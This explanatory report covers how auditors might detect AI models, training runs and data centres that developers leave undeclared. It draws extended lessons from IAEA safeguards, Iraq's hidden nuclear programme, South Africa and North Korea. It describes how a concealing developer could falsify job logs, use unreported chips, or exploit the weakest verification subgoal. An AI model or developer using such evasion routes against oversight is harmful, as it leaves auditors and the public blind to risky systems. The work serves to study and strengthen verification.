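# Detecting undeclared AI development when audits cover only what developers disclose

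## Whether a declaration is true and whether it is complete

Detecting undeclared AI development means finding the models, training runs and data centres that an AI developer has not reported to the people who check its work. Most outside checks begin with what the developer hands over. Suppose a company submits a model to an evaluator, along with a file stating when it trained the model, how much computing power it used, how the model scored on tests of dangerous skills and which safeguards it added. The evaluator confirms that every statement is true, but engineers at the company are also using a second, much stronger model that nobody has mentioned. The audit therefore misses the system most likely to cause harm, even though it contains no mistakes.

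Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An unreleased model is not necessarily undeclared. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so that model's existence is public. But outsiders cannot tell from such an announcement how many other unreleased models a company has.

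### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is a state's or developer's report on its own materials, models, computing or activities. It is correct if every statement in it is true, and complete if it includes everything required. A declaration can have either property without the other. If a developer has to declare five models and accurately describes only one, its declaration is correct but incomplete. If it lists all five but understates the computing used for one of them, the declaration is complete but incorrect.

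The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines nuclear material or activities as "undeclared" when a state has not reported them although its agreements require it to. Reporting duties for AI are recent and uneven, so that definition would leave out much of what an auditor needs to know. For AI, undeclared activity therefore also includes unreported work that would matter to the audit even though no rule required a report.

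Checking the records in a declaration cannot show that the declaration is complete. If a fraction p of the records are false, an auditor who picks k records at random will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives an example in which 3,200 random checks expose misreporting in 0.1% of records with a probability of 96%, however many records there are. But a record that the developer left out of the declaration cannot be selected, even if the auditor checks every record in it.

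Their own proposal avoids this problem by having the auditor sample from a list that the operator did not compile. A device on a data centre's cables would take a digital fingerprint of everything that passes in or out, and the operator would later have to produce data to match whichever fingerprints the auditor chose. Evidence of completeness always needs an outside source like this, whether it is a total that the declared items should add up to, a physical trace of the missing activity or a person who knows about it.

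A claim of completeness also needs a defined scope, because nobody can show that a list is complete without first settling what it should cover. *IAEA safeguards and detection of undeclared nuclear activities*, a conference paper from the early 1990s, observed that the issue of completeness arises only under "full scope" safeguards, which cover all of a state's nuclear material. Where an agreement covers only certain named items, the state has nothing to leave out. A developer that volunteers one model for testing is in much the same position, because it has made no claim about its other models.

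### What nuclear inspectors look for

Nuclear inspectors have the longest experience with this problem, which became urgent for them in 1991 with the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme. Their work centres on uranium and plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium enriched to a few per cent fuels most power stations, while highly enriched uranium, at 20% or above, can serve in a bomb. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and chemical processing can separate it for use as fresh fuel or in weapons. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that inspectors concentrate on these materials because obtaining them is the hardest step in making a bomb, and because they are rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track.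 Even small amounts matter, since the IAEA considers that the possibility of a bomb cannot be excluded once a state has about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five states as nuclear powers. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, which are the inspections and analysis the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Each of these states signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. The agency therefore tries to detect the diversion of declared material, the undeclared production or processing of material at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities elsewhere in the country.

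In its annual findings, the IAEA distinguishes between whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* gives figures for 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, which widens reporting and access. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 of these states. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed.

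### Models, computing and audits

In AI the thing to be tracked is less distinct. A developer trains a model by passing large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. During training the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can run any of them or train it further. One training project can therefore leave behind dozens of usable systems. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a leading developer typically has, besides its public product, multiple checkpoints, research models, preview builds for partners, versions adapted for single customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public gets. Some of these are in internal use, meaning the developer's own staff use them for research, development and operations.

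Computing, or compute, is easier to count. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Computing capacity is often measured in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia processor, so that inspectors can add up chips of different makes. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. Five thousand of them, running for 90 days at 40% of that speed, would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Auditors can use capacity, time and rate of use to calculate the most work a data centre could have done, then compare that total with the developer's declared jobs.

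Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" to mean measuring or characterising a model, a system or the organisation behind it. The most familiar kind is a model evaluation, in which a tester might ask a model to write working attack code or deceive a user. An audit is a broader, systematic outside examination of a developer's claims or its compliance with rules, and may include model tests. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", where an audit examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one elsewhere in the company. The favourable finding about the first system is still true, and misleads only if someone takes it as a finding about the whole company.

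### Four things to verify

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts an IAEA framework to large-scale computing and divides verification into four subgoals. Two concern what a developer has declared, and the other two what it has not.

| Subgoal | What the inspector must establish | How a developer could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Declared models and outputs arose as the developer claims | It describes a training run other than the one that produced the model |
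| 1B | Declared models, data and code have the required properties | It openly declares a model that lacks a required approval |
| 2A | Declared jobs account for all large-scale use of known data centres | It slips an extra training run into a data centre that inspectors know about |
| 2B | No hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips exist | It trains a model at a site that nobody has reported |

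The division covers all uses of computing, because if declared uses comply with the rules and there are no undeclared uses, then all uses comply. The lower half of the table is closest to nuclear practice. 2A resembles the search for undeclared production at declared nuclear sites, and 2B resembles the search for undeclared activity in the rest of the country.

Most model evaluations address only 1B. A tester who finds that a model cannot help with a novel cyberattack has learned a property of that model. The test does not show whether the developer trained the model in the way it says (1A), and in short audits the tester usually takes the developer's word for it. Nor does the test show whether the developer has other models (2A and 2B). Baker and colleagues remark that one could have a perfect set of evaluations and still be unaware of hidden models that ought to undergo them.

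Giving auditors more resources does not by itself help them find undeclared models. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied access, data and compute across three auditing tasks. Data and compute mattered more in traditional fairness audits, while access to the model mattered more in detecting manipulation and lies. An auditor could to some extent make up for a shortage of one resource with more of another. But all three resources help an auditor examine a model they already know about, and the auditor would still need some way to learn that another model exists.

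Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, ranging from a few weeks' work on one system to continuous verification that assumes the company is trying to deceive its auditors. They say audits at the two lower levels cannot detect undisclosed training runs. Audits at the third level could detect major ones if the auditors had an adequate account of the company's computing, and those at the fourth could detect even fairly small ones. In January 2026, they judged the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible.

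The subgoals also show where a system of checks is weakest. A developer that wants to break a rule needs to evade the checks on only one subgoal, and will sensibly choose the one where it is least likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors would catch a violation of 1A, 1B or 2A 95 times in 100, but a hidden data centre only 20 times in 100. The chance of catching a determined violator is then about 20%, and further spending on model tests will not raise it. However, Baker and colleagues note that a hidden data centre may cost so much that a violator prefers a riskier route. A violator may also spread a breach across several subgoals, keeping each part below the size that inspectors look for, so they suggest a margin of safety, such as halving the threshold for each subgoal.

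A research project can reasonably address only part of the table. Cankaya and colleagues designed their device for 1A and 2A and excluded undeclared computing hardware (2B). The framework itself covers only work on the scale of thousands of advanced chips over several months, so even success on all four would miss anything smaller. This threshold keeps inspectors away from small firms and home computers, but it also leaves out small deployments of powerful models. Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model may not need mass deployment to be dangerous.

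### Three reasons for a gap

When an auditor finds a model or a block of computing that a declaration omits, the omission has three possible explanations, which call for different remedies.

An item may be missing from a declaration because no rule required it. Nuclear safeguards have always had such exclusions. Under a comprehensive agreement, the main accounting procedures do not apply to uranium still in mining or ore processing, and a state may ask to exempt gram quantities used inside instruments. Similarly, an AI developer may not have to report a model that falls below a computing threshold or that it never releases. The developer has broken no duty in such cases, so the remedy is to change the rule rather than to improve detection. The Additional Protocol did this when it required states to report on their uranium mines. Once the duty is widened, a developer that still leaves the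 item out is making an incomplete declaration and can face a penalty.

The developer may instead have overlooked the item, since a company with many checkpoints, variants and experiments can lose track of its own work. The remedy is better internal record-keeping and an auditor who compares one set of records with another. Ordinary audit methods suit this case well because the developer has no reason to obstruct them and the forgotten work has left traces in logs, bills and staff memories.

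A developer may also leave a project out of its declaration deliberately. The IAEA's glossary describes how states might conceal a diversion of nuclear material by falsifying records, borrowing material from another site for the length of an inspection, replacing real fuel with dummy fuel, or obstructing inspectors' access. An AI developer could similarly falsify its job logs or move a project to chips it has not reported. Asking that developer more questions is then of limited use. Auditors need evidence from sources the developer does not control, and penalties severe enough to deter concealment.

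The three cases can look identical at first. Brundage and colleagues note that a company that fails to account for its own computing may not fully understand what it is doing, or may be trying to mislead its auditors. An auditor who treats every omission as fraud will lose goodwill over clerical errors, while one who treats every omission as an oversight will keep accepting corrected paperwork from a developer that is lying.

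An article in the IAEA's own bulletin held that the completeness problem cannot be effectively addressed without a high level of cooperation from the state. A state is much more likely to cooperate when the cause is a loose rule or a lost record than when it is hiding something. Baker and colleagues point out, though, that an agreement can make non-cooperation itself a violation, and that inspectors may presume, as they do in the nuclear field, that a party that refuses to cooperate has something to hide.

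## How inspectors checked declared nuclear material and missed Iraq's programme

Before 1991, nuclear safeguards worked like a financial audit of uranium and plutonium. A state reported what it held, and inspectors checked its records against their own measurements. This was a good way to learn whether declared material had gone missing, but Iraq built most of its secret weapons programme from uranium, equipment and buildings it had never declared.

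### How the accounts worked

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972) sets out the standard terms for a comprehensive agreement. The state had to send an initial report on all nuclear material subject to safeguards within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement took effect. Inspectors checked the report, and the agency used it to open an inventory, which it updated from later reports and its own inspections.

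The state also supplied design information on each facility, including its purpose, capacity and layout, and the path nuclear material took through it. The IAEA used this to divide the facility into one or more material balance areas, which are zones where all nuclear material entering or leaving can be measured at the boundaries.

Within each area, the operator recorded every receipt and shipment, and periodically stopped to measure all the material on hand. The state passed the results to the IAEA. Inspectors then compared the state's reports with the operator's records, counted and weighed items, measured their radiation and sent samples to a laboratory. Seals and cameras covered the periods between visits. A broken seal showed that somebody had opened a container, and footage could show whether anybody had moved fuel, so inspectors did not have to remeasure everything at each visit.

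Inspectors could see only a small part of a site. On routine visits they had access to "strategic points", which the state and the agency had agreed in advance were sufficient for measuring and watching the declared material. They normally gave 24 hours' notice at plants that handled plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice at most others, although the agreement allowed some unannounced visits. States could object to individual inspectors. The agency had to ask for no more information than it needed and avoid hampering the state's nuclear industry.

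### Material unaccounted for

At the end of each accounting period, inspectors calculated the "material unaccounted for", or MUF, in each area:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A factory that makes reactor fuel containing plutonium might start the period with 120 kg of plutonium, receive 300 kg and ship 310 kg. Its books would then show 110 kg remaining. If staff measure the stock and find 108.5 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 120 + 300 − 310 − 108.5 = 1.5 kg.

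The missing 1.5 kg was not necessarily stolen. Scales and chemical analyses are imprecise, and some plutonium sticks to pipes and equipment, so the IAEA gives limits of accuracy with each MUF figure. Suppose that the measurement errors in this factory are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 kg, and that inspectors investigate whenever MUF exceeds 4 kg. Random error alone would then trigger an investigation about 2% of the time, and a MUF of 1.5 kg would cause no concern.

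Inspectors also need to know how large a loss they are looking for. The IAEA's benchmark is the "significant quantity", the amount that might be enough for one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. About 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% contains that much uranium-235, as does 125 kg enriched to 20%. For natural uranium, which needs much more processing, the significant quantity is 10 tons.

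Detection probability is the chance that a check finds a violation of a given size if one exists. In the example, MUF would exceed the 4 kg limit about 98% of the time if somebody removed 8 kg of plutonium, but only half the time if they removed 4 kg.

The method works less well in larger plants, because the same percentage error is a larger weight of material. In a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a standard deviation of only 0.3% is 24 kg. If inspectors again investigated only discrepancies above two standard deviations, or 48 kg, they would have about a 5% chance of noticing the loss of 8 kg, not much higher than their 2% chance of a false alarm. This problem arose at reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, describe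 how states and the agency had to draw up special guidelines for the largest of these plants, where accounting could not detect the loss of one significant quantity over a year.

The IAEA also set timeliness goals, because detecting a diversion is of little use after the state has built a bomb. The goals reflected how long a state would need to convert the material for use in a weapon. Inspectors aimed to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, of the same materials in used fuel within three months, and of low-enriched or natural uranium within one year. They relied on MUF to reveal slow losses over a whole accounting period, and on visits during the period to reveal sudden ones.

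### A separate supply of material

All four terms in the MUF equation describe material in a declared area. Suppose the state in the example also makes 20 kg of plutonium at a secret site. The factory's opening stock, receipts, shipments and closing stock all stay the same, so MUF is still 1.5 kg. Neither more precise scales nor a seal on every container in the factory would reveal the secret plutonium.

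Secret material can even pass through a declared building without causing a discrepancy in the accounts. If technicians bring in an unreported amount x after one stocktaking and remove it before the next, the true receipts and the true shipments both rise by x, and the two changes cancel out. Inspectors would detect the material only if they caught it on its way in or out, or found traces of its use.

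Carlson and colleagues explain that the agency's planners assumed a state making bombs would have undeclared facilities, and designed inspections to catch material moving between those and the declared ones. The planners also recognised that a state might run a secret programme with no such transfers, which they thought inspectors could not detect with the methods of the time. Searching for secret sites was also politically difficult, and an account from the period dismissed the idea of inspectors "roaming around in sovereign States" as universally unacceptable. The planners expected that if a government's intelligence services discovered a hidden programme, the government would tell the agency.

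The IAEA's public findings, like its inspections, covered only nuclear material under safeguards. In its statement for 1986, which Carlson and colleagues reproduce, the agency considered it reasonable to conclude that nuclear material "under Agency safeguards" had remained in peaceful use or was otherwise adequately accounted for. A reader could easily mistake this for reassurance about whole countries.

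### What Iraq was hiding

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, whose inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) lists three declared facilities there: two research reactors and a laboratory that made fuel. The inspectors saw these and the declared material inside them. The site also had buildings that Iraq had never declared and inspectors had never entered, some of them next to ones under inspection. There, Iraqi scientists separated plutonium, converted uranium into the compounds used for enrichment, tested enrichment equipment and worked on a neutron initiator, the part of a bomb that starts the chain reaction.

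Iraq also misused facilities that inspectors visited. According to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), it secretly made several kilograms of uranium fuel, irradiated the fuel in one of its declared reactors and then extracted plutonium from it. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from a US government laboratory, a specialist with experience of the Iraq inspections recalls that routine visits took place every April and November. This predictable schedule left Iraq time to use the inspected buildings for other work between visits.

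The larger plants were far from Tuwaitha. Iraq tried several ways of enriching uranium and worked most on electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS). This method sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than that of uranium-238, so the two reach different collectors. Iraq built one EMIS plant at Tarmiya and was building another at Ash Sharqat. It was also developing gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outwards, and was building a plant for them at Al Furat. It had experimented with chemical enrichment and with gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers, but gave up diffusion in 1987. Iraq was also building a plant at Al Atheer to develop and make the weapons.

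Of the plants at Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat, Al Furat and Al Atheer, only Tarmiya had begun working with nuclear material when the Gulf War started in January 1991. According to an assessment on exportcontrols.info by a participant in the later inspections, Iraq's enrichment programme was expected to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s.

These plants relied on uranium that inspectors were not counting. The secret programme used more than 100 tons of uranium ore concentrate that Iraq had produced itself at Al Qaim. Even allowing for the other elements in the concentrate, this was several times the significant quantity of natural uranium, and none of it appeared in any material balance. Iraq had also imported large quantities of concentrate from Niger and Portugal, but Rosenthal and colleagues found that it declared this material properly and did not misuse it.

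Iraq could lawfully leave much of its programme unreported. The exclusion for mining and ore processing covered its home-produced uranium until it was pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. Workshops that made magnets or centrifuge parts were also excluded, because they held no nuclear material. A state did not have to submit design information until 180 days before it brought nuclear material into a new plant, so it could lawfully keep the plant secret until it was nearly finished. Foreign companies sold Iraq specialised power supplies and centrifuge components, and their governments did not have to notify the IAEA. A state could also ask to exempt up to 10 tons of natural uranium from safeguards, an amount equal to the significant quantity. Iraq used exempted material in small experiments at Tuwaitha.

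Other omissions were plain violations. Iraq had to declare its uranium once it was purified, but it processed this material at a conversion plant at Al Jesira and enriched some at Tarmiya without telling the agency. It also didn't report the fuel it irradiated to produce plutonium, as it was required to do.

### How the programme came to light

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors new authority. Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April 1991, set the terms of the ceasefire and instructed the IAEA to inspect Iraq's nuclear capabilities at once and to destroy, remove or render harmless anything usable for nuclear weapons. The inspectors were to start from Iraq's declarations, but a new UN body, the Special Commission, could name additional sites for them to visit. On 15 April the IAEA formed an Action Team to do this work.

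According to the IAEA chronology, Iraq declared on 18 April that it had nothing covered by the resolution. The head of the Action Team asked for clarification, and on 27 April Iraq sent a list of nuclear materials and facilities. The first inspection, in May, mainly checked that list at Tuwaitha, but the team also visited Tarmiya at short notice. At least one government had suspected Tarmiya before the war. Officials, who expected centrifuges rather than EMIS, had told the inspectors to look there for signs of uranium enrichment.

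Rosenthal and colleagues report that further tips from governments directed the second team, which arrived on 22 June, to other sites connected with EMIS and to places where Iraq was concealing the equipment. At Abu Ghraib and Falluja, Iraqi officials refused to let the inspectors in. They took material away even after the chief inspector had ordered them to leave everything in place. Photographs strengthened the suspicion that the material came from an enrichment programme. By the time the team left on 4 July, it had concluded that Iraq was enriching uranium by EMIS. Three days later Iraq admitted to a substantial enrichment programme and named four methods it had explored.

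On 18 July the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents member states, found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement. At the start of the fourth inspection, on 27 July, Iraqi officials handed over another list that included previously undeclared nuclear material and confirmed the secret plutonium work. The inspectors also found a large centrifuge production site. Later, information from a government led the sixth team to a store of documents about the weapons programme.

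The inspectors therefore had physical access and foreign intelligence, and needed both. Rosenthal and colleagues do not say how the governments had learned about the Iraqi sites, but overhead imagery is one way to obtain such leads. In a dispute with North Korea soon afterwards, the United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures that appeared to be hidden stores of nuclear waste. A photograph or a tip can only suggest where to look. The informants had the wrong enrichment method in mind, and the inspectors had to visit Tarmiya to learn what the plant did.

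Iraq kept revising its story for years. In 1997, Iraqi officials told inspectors that Iraq's intelligence service had played no part in secret purchases for the programme. When the inspectors produced documents proving otherwise, the officials said its role had been so minor that they had forgotten it. The IAEA's *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1997) records the exchange. Excavations at a liquid nitrogen plant that year also uncovered components for electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) that Iraq had not declared.

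### Whether the inspectors failed

Safeguards inspectors worked in Iraq for years without finding its weapons programme. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard University, writes that inspections "had failed to detect" it. That description is hard to dispute, but it is much less fair as a criticism of the inspectors, who lacked the access and information they needed to find the programme.

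Formally, the IAEA had the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards covered undeclared material too. But the procedures in its model agreement deal almost entirely with what the state has declared, so inspectors at Tuwaitha had no routine way to enter undeclared buildings next to the ones they inspected.

The agreement did allow special inspections beyond the agreed points if the agency found the state's information inadequate. The agency first had to consult the state, and if the state refused, the Board could call for urgent action. But officials came to see the procedure as confrontational and thought they needed a compelling case before using it. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have followed up a tip about Tarmiya a year earlier without much stronger evidence. Robert Kelley, who took part in the Iraq inspections, argues in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*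 (2023) that the IAEA has in practice forfeited its right to special inspections by hardly ever using them.

Governments had evidence that might have made such a case, but they did not give it to the IAEA. In the year before the war, they were tracking and intercepting Iraq's attempts to buy centrifuge equipment. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that governments may not have shared the evidence because it did not point to a particular site, so the agency could not have acted on it.

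The agency was partly to blame. It made no systematic use of published information, although the specialist interviewed by PNNL says that by the late 1980s open sources contained clear signs of Iraq's interest in centrifuges. The agency could have asked Iraq about these signs without any new powers. A search of open sources would probably have exposed the interest in centrifuges but missed EMIS, Iraq's largest enrichment effort. The centrifuge programme left a trail of foreign purchases, while EMIS relied mostly on Iraqi work and stayed secret. Iraqi officials later told the IAEA that the project responsible for much of the weapons programme had avoided foreign help because the risk of discovery outweighed the technical benefit.

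The inspectors' failure to detect the plutonium work is the hardest to excuse, because Iraq did some of it in a reactor under inspection and detecting such misuse was part of their job. However, several kilograms of uranium fuel could yield only a small fraction of their weight in plutonium, far below the 8 kg that inspections aimed to detect. The Belfer Center's explanation that inspectors missed the programme because it had no obvious links to declared activities is also only partly right. Links existed, but they were too small for the accounting system to detect or were in buildings that inspectors did not enter.

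Experts disagree about the thinking behind the system. Its planners had considered that a state might cheat, but they directed their checks at states that would cheat with declared material. The one-month deadline for detecting stolen plutonium makes sense only if the state might already have a secret plant ready to turn it into a weapon, and Carlson and colleagues confirm that the planners assumed this. The specialist in the PNNL interview therefore seems to oversimplify in saying that the system's main flaw was an assumption that any country that had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty would keep its promise. The specialist is more persuasive in arguing that the weakness reflected what governments as a whole wanted from inspections, and that only a change in the agency's rights could have exposed the full programme.

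### The Action Team's powers

Resolution 687 supplied those rights in Iraq. The table compares them with the terms of a routine inspection.

| | Routine inspection before 1991 | Action Team in Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Verify declared material and facilities | Uncover the past programme, eliminate it and monitor Iraq afterwards |
| Places | Agreed strategic points | Anywhere in the country |
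| Notice | Usually 24 hours or a week | None required |
| Documents | Accounting and operating records for declared material | Any document the team requested |
| People | No general right to interviews | Anyone the team needed to question |
| Methods | Mainly measurements, samples, seals and cameras | Any technology the team considered useful |

The mission was also far larger than a normal inspection. Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate's *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997) counts 34 IAEA teams between May 1991 and July 1997. They carried out 573 inspections and spent 5,057 inspector-days in the country, or about 800 a year. By comparison, the standard safeguards agreement allowed at most 50 inspector-days a year for routine inspection of a reactor. The figures for Iraq exclude the continuous monitoring that ran alongside, in which the monitoring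 group had carried out more than 1,000 further inspections by October 1997, most without notice.

The IAEA could not have done this with its usual staff. Its inspectors were experts in measuring and accounting for nuclear material, but the work in Iraq required people who understood bomb design, centrifuges and military industry. Kelley describes a quasi-military operation that relied on outside specialists and on transport and supplies from the United Nations. The inspectors had unlimited rights of access, but Iraq still refused them entry at Abu Ghraib and Falluja. The Security Council now responded to such refusals. It sent a high-level delegation to Baghdad within days, and in August declared Iraq in material breach of the ceasefire terms.

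The specialist in the PNNL interview calls these "dream conditions for verification" and believes no country would agree to them unless forced to, for instance after losing a war. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement the IAEA later offered to states, gives inspectors much more access than they had before 1991, but far less than the Action Team had in Iraq.

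## What inspectors gained after 1991 to look for undeclared nuclear activity

After the discovery in Iraq, the IAEA needed ways to search for hidden work in countries that had not lost a war and could refuse. It first tried to use its existing powers more fully. Inspections in South Africa and North Korea tested those powers, and in May 1997 the Board of Governors approved the model for a new agreement, the Additional Protocol.

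### New uses for old powers

In November 1991 the agency's staff asked the Board to confirm that inspectors could request special inspections at undeclared places as well as declared ones. The Board reaffirmed the right on 25 February 1992, but added that such inspections "should only occur on rare occasions". Rosenthal and colleagues find this ambiguous, because the Board may have expected few violations or may have wanted special inspections to remain a last resort even when there was something to investigate.

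The staff had also proposed using information from outside the safeguards system, including intelligence from governments. Some members objected, and the Board's decision did not mention the proposal. Germany and Belgium complained at the same meeting. The German representative argued that the agency's Director General, Hans Blix, had a duty to use all the information available to him, whatever its source.

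A change to the rules on design information helped close a gap that Iraq had used. From 1992, the International Atomic Energy Agency asked states to report a plant as soon as they decided to build it, instead of 180 days before nuclear material entered it. The new deadline went into the technical arrangements that accompany each safeguards agreement, so it did not require a new treaty. Once a state had accepted the deadline, building a plant in secret was a violation, perhaps years before any nuclear material arrived.

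In 1993 the Board added a voluntary scheme for reporting trade in nuclear material and exports of specialised equipment. An exporter's report can help the agency find undeclared activity because it shows what another country has bought. According to the *IAEA Bulletin* (1999), 52 states had taken part by late 1999, and the agency had received about 450 reports on equipment and non-nuclear materials.

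### South Africa's past production

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, after building and running uranium enrichment plants outside safeguards. That September, the IAEA's General Conference of all member states asked the agency to verify that South Africa's declaration was complete.

Inspectors therefore had to reconstruct what the plants had produced. According to a 2003 article for the IAEA by Richard Hooper, a former IAEA official, this involves going through each plant's operating history, comparing the declared facilities and stocks with other information, and resolving inconsistencies.

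For an enrichment plant, inspectors can use the fact that the uranium-235 fed into the plant must end up in either the enriched product or the depleted waste. Ignoring small amounts left in the equipment, the weight of the product is:

P = F × (x_F − x_W) ÷ (x_P − x_W)

Here F is the weight of uranium fed in, and x_F, x_W and x_P are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, waste and product. Suppose a plant took in 10,000 kg of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and its waste contains 0.3%. It should have made about 46 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. If the state declares only 16 kg, the missing 30 kg might be enough for a bomb. But if the waste actually contains 0.4%, the plant could have made only about 35 kg. Inspectors therefore have to measure the waste as carefully as the product and know that the feed records are complete.

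South Africa's first report did not mention its past weapons programme. It arguably did not have to, if the country no longer held any weapons or undeclared material. The inspectors investigated a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, under a concrete pad that South Africa was using for vehicle maintenance, and an abandoned nuclear facility just outside the fence of the Pelindaba research site. Their questions about these places, and about discrepancies in the country's stock of nuclear material, contributed to South Africa's decision to disclose the programme. In 1993 it announced that it had built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them.

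The IAEA added weapons experts to its team in South Africa, and the team could visit any relevant place and interview former managers and workers. The agency eventually reported no indication that South Africa's declared inventory was incomplete. Hooper notes that this kind of check may require access to people and places that a state has no legal duty to provide, so it depended heavily on South Africa's willingness to help.

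### North Korea's initial report

North Korea was less cooperative. Its safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and it declared a small reactor at Yongbyon and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was really a large reprocessing plant. Its officials said the plant had separated plutonium only once, producing less than 100 grams from a few dozen damaged fuel elements.

Inspectors took plutonium samples and wiped surfaces inside the plant's glove boxes, sealed cabinets where staff handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. The results indicated several rounds of reprocessing.

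One way to distinguish such rounds is to work out when each sample of plutonium was last purified. Plutonium from a reactor includes the isotope plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time since purification is:

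t = 20.6 years × ln(1 + R)

A ratio of 0.05 gives an age of about one year, and a ratio of 0.16 about three years. If all the plutonium came from one round of reprocessing, all the samples should give about the same date.

Inspectors could not use these methods to establish how much plutonium North Korea had made. Examining its nuclear waste would have helped, and the United States had supplied satellite images of two structures that seemed to contain some. Rosenthal and colleagues report that the images left the Board "stunned to silence". North Korea said the structures were military and refused to let inspectors in.

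In 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection in North Korea. The agency had carried out only one before, at the invitation of Romania's government. North Korea refused, and when the Board gave it three months to comply, it threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board found it in breach of its agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council, which also failed to get the inspectors in. North Korea later agreed with the United States to freeze the Yongbyon facilities under IAEA supervision, but a decade after the dispute began the agency still could not say whether the initial report was complete.

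The inspectors exposed North Korea's false declaration without any new legal powers. Rosenthal and colleagues think this was probably easier because the suspected activities took place at or next to declared facilities. If North Korea had done all its reprocessing at a remote secret plant, the inspectors would have had no glove boxes from which to take swipe samples.

### How a swipe sample reveals enrichment

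Swipe samples can also expose undeclared enrichment. Most enrichment plants handle uranium as uranium hexafluoride gas. When a little escapes, it reacts with moisture in the air and forms microscopic particles that settle on floors, pipes and clothing. Each particle has the same mix of uranium isotopes as the gas that produced it.

An inspector wipes a surface with a clean cloth and seals it in a bag to keep out other dust. Laboratory analysts then measure the isotopes in individual particles with a mass spectrometer, which separates atoms by mass. If a plant has declared enrichment only up to 5% but a particle contains 60% uranium-235, the state has to explain the discrepancy.

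Measuring particles one at a time can reveal highly enriched uranium that an average would hide. If a cloth picks up 1,000 particles enriched to 4% and one of the same size enriched to 90%, the uranium on the cloth would average about 4.1% uranium-235, which would look normal for a plant making reactor fuel.

The agency first used environmental sampling in Iraq and later tested it in eleven countries. Its clean laboratory near Vienna became fully operational in 1996. By late 1999, inspectors had taken baseline samples at 12 enrichment plants and 77 groups of hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material remotely. At hot cells, inspectors look for traces of undeclared plutonium production or separation.

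A particle does not show how much material a plant produced, and it may have arrived on second-hand equipment or someone's shoes. Inspectors who find an unexpected particle therefore have reason to ask questions, but they need other evidence to establish what happened.

### Programme 93+2

In 1993 the agency set up Programme 93+2, named for its starting year and planned two-year length. Hooper managed the programme, working with six task officers and representatives from the legal and external relations divisions. They examined and tested ways to strengthen safeguards, many of which came from the agency's expert advisory group.

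An important part of the work was to separate what the agency could already do from what required states to sign a new agreement.

| Subject | Possible under existing agreements | Added by the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| New plants | Design information as soon as a state decides to build | General plans for the next ten years |
| Nuclear sites | Routine access to agreed points | Access to all buildings at short notice |
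| Environmental samples | Anywhere inspectors already have access | Other places, if the agency thinks it necessary |
| Uranium mines | No routine reports or visits | Reports and access |
| Equipment exports | Voluntary reports | Compulsory reports |
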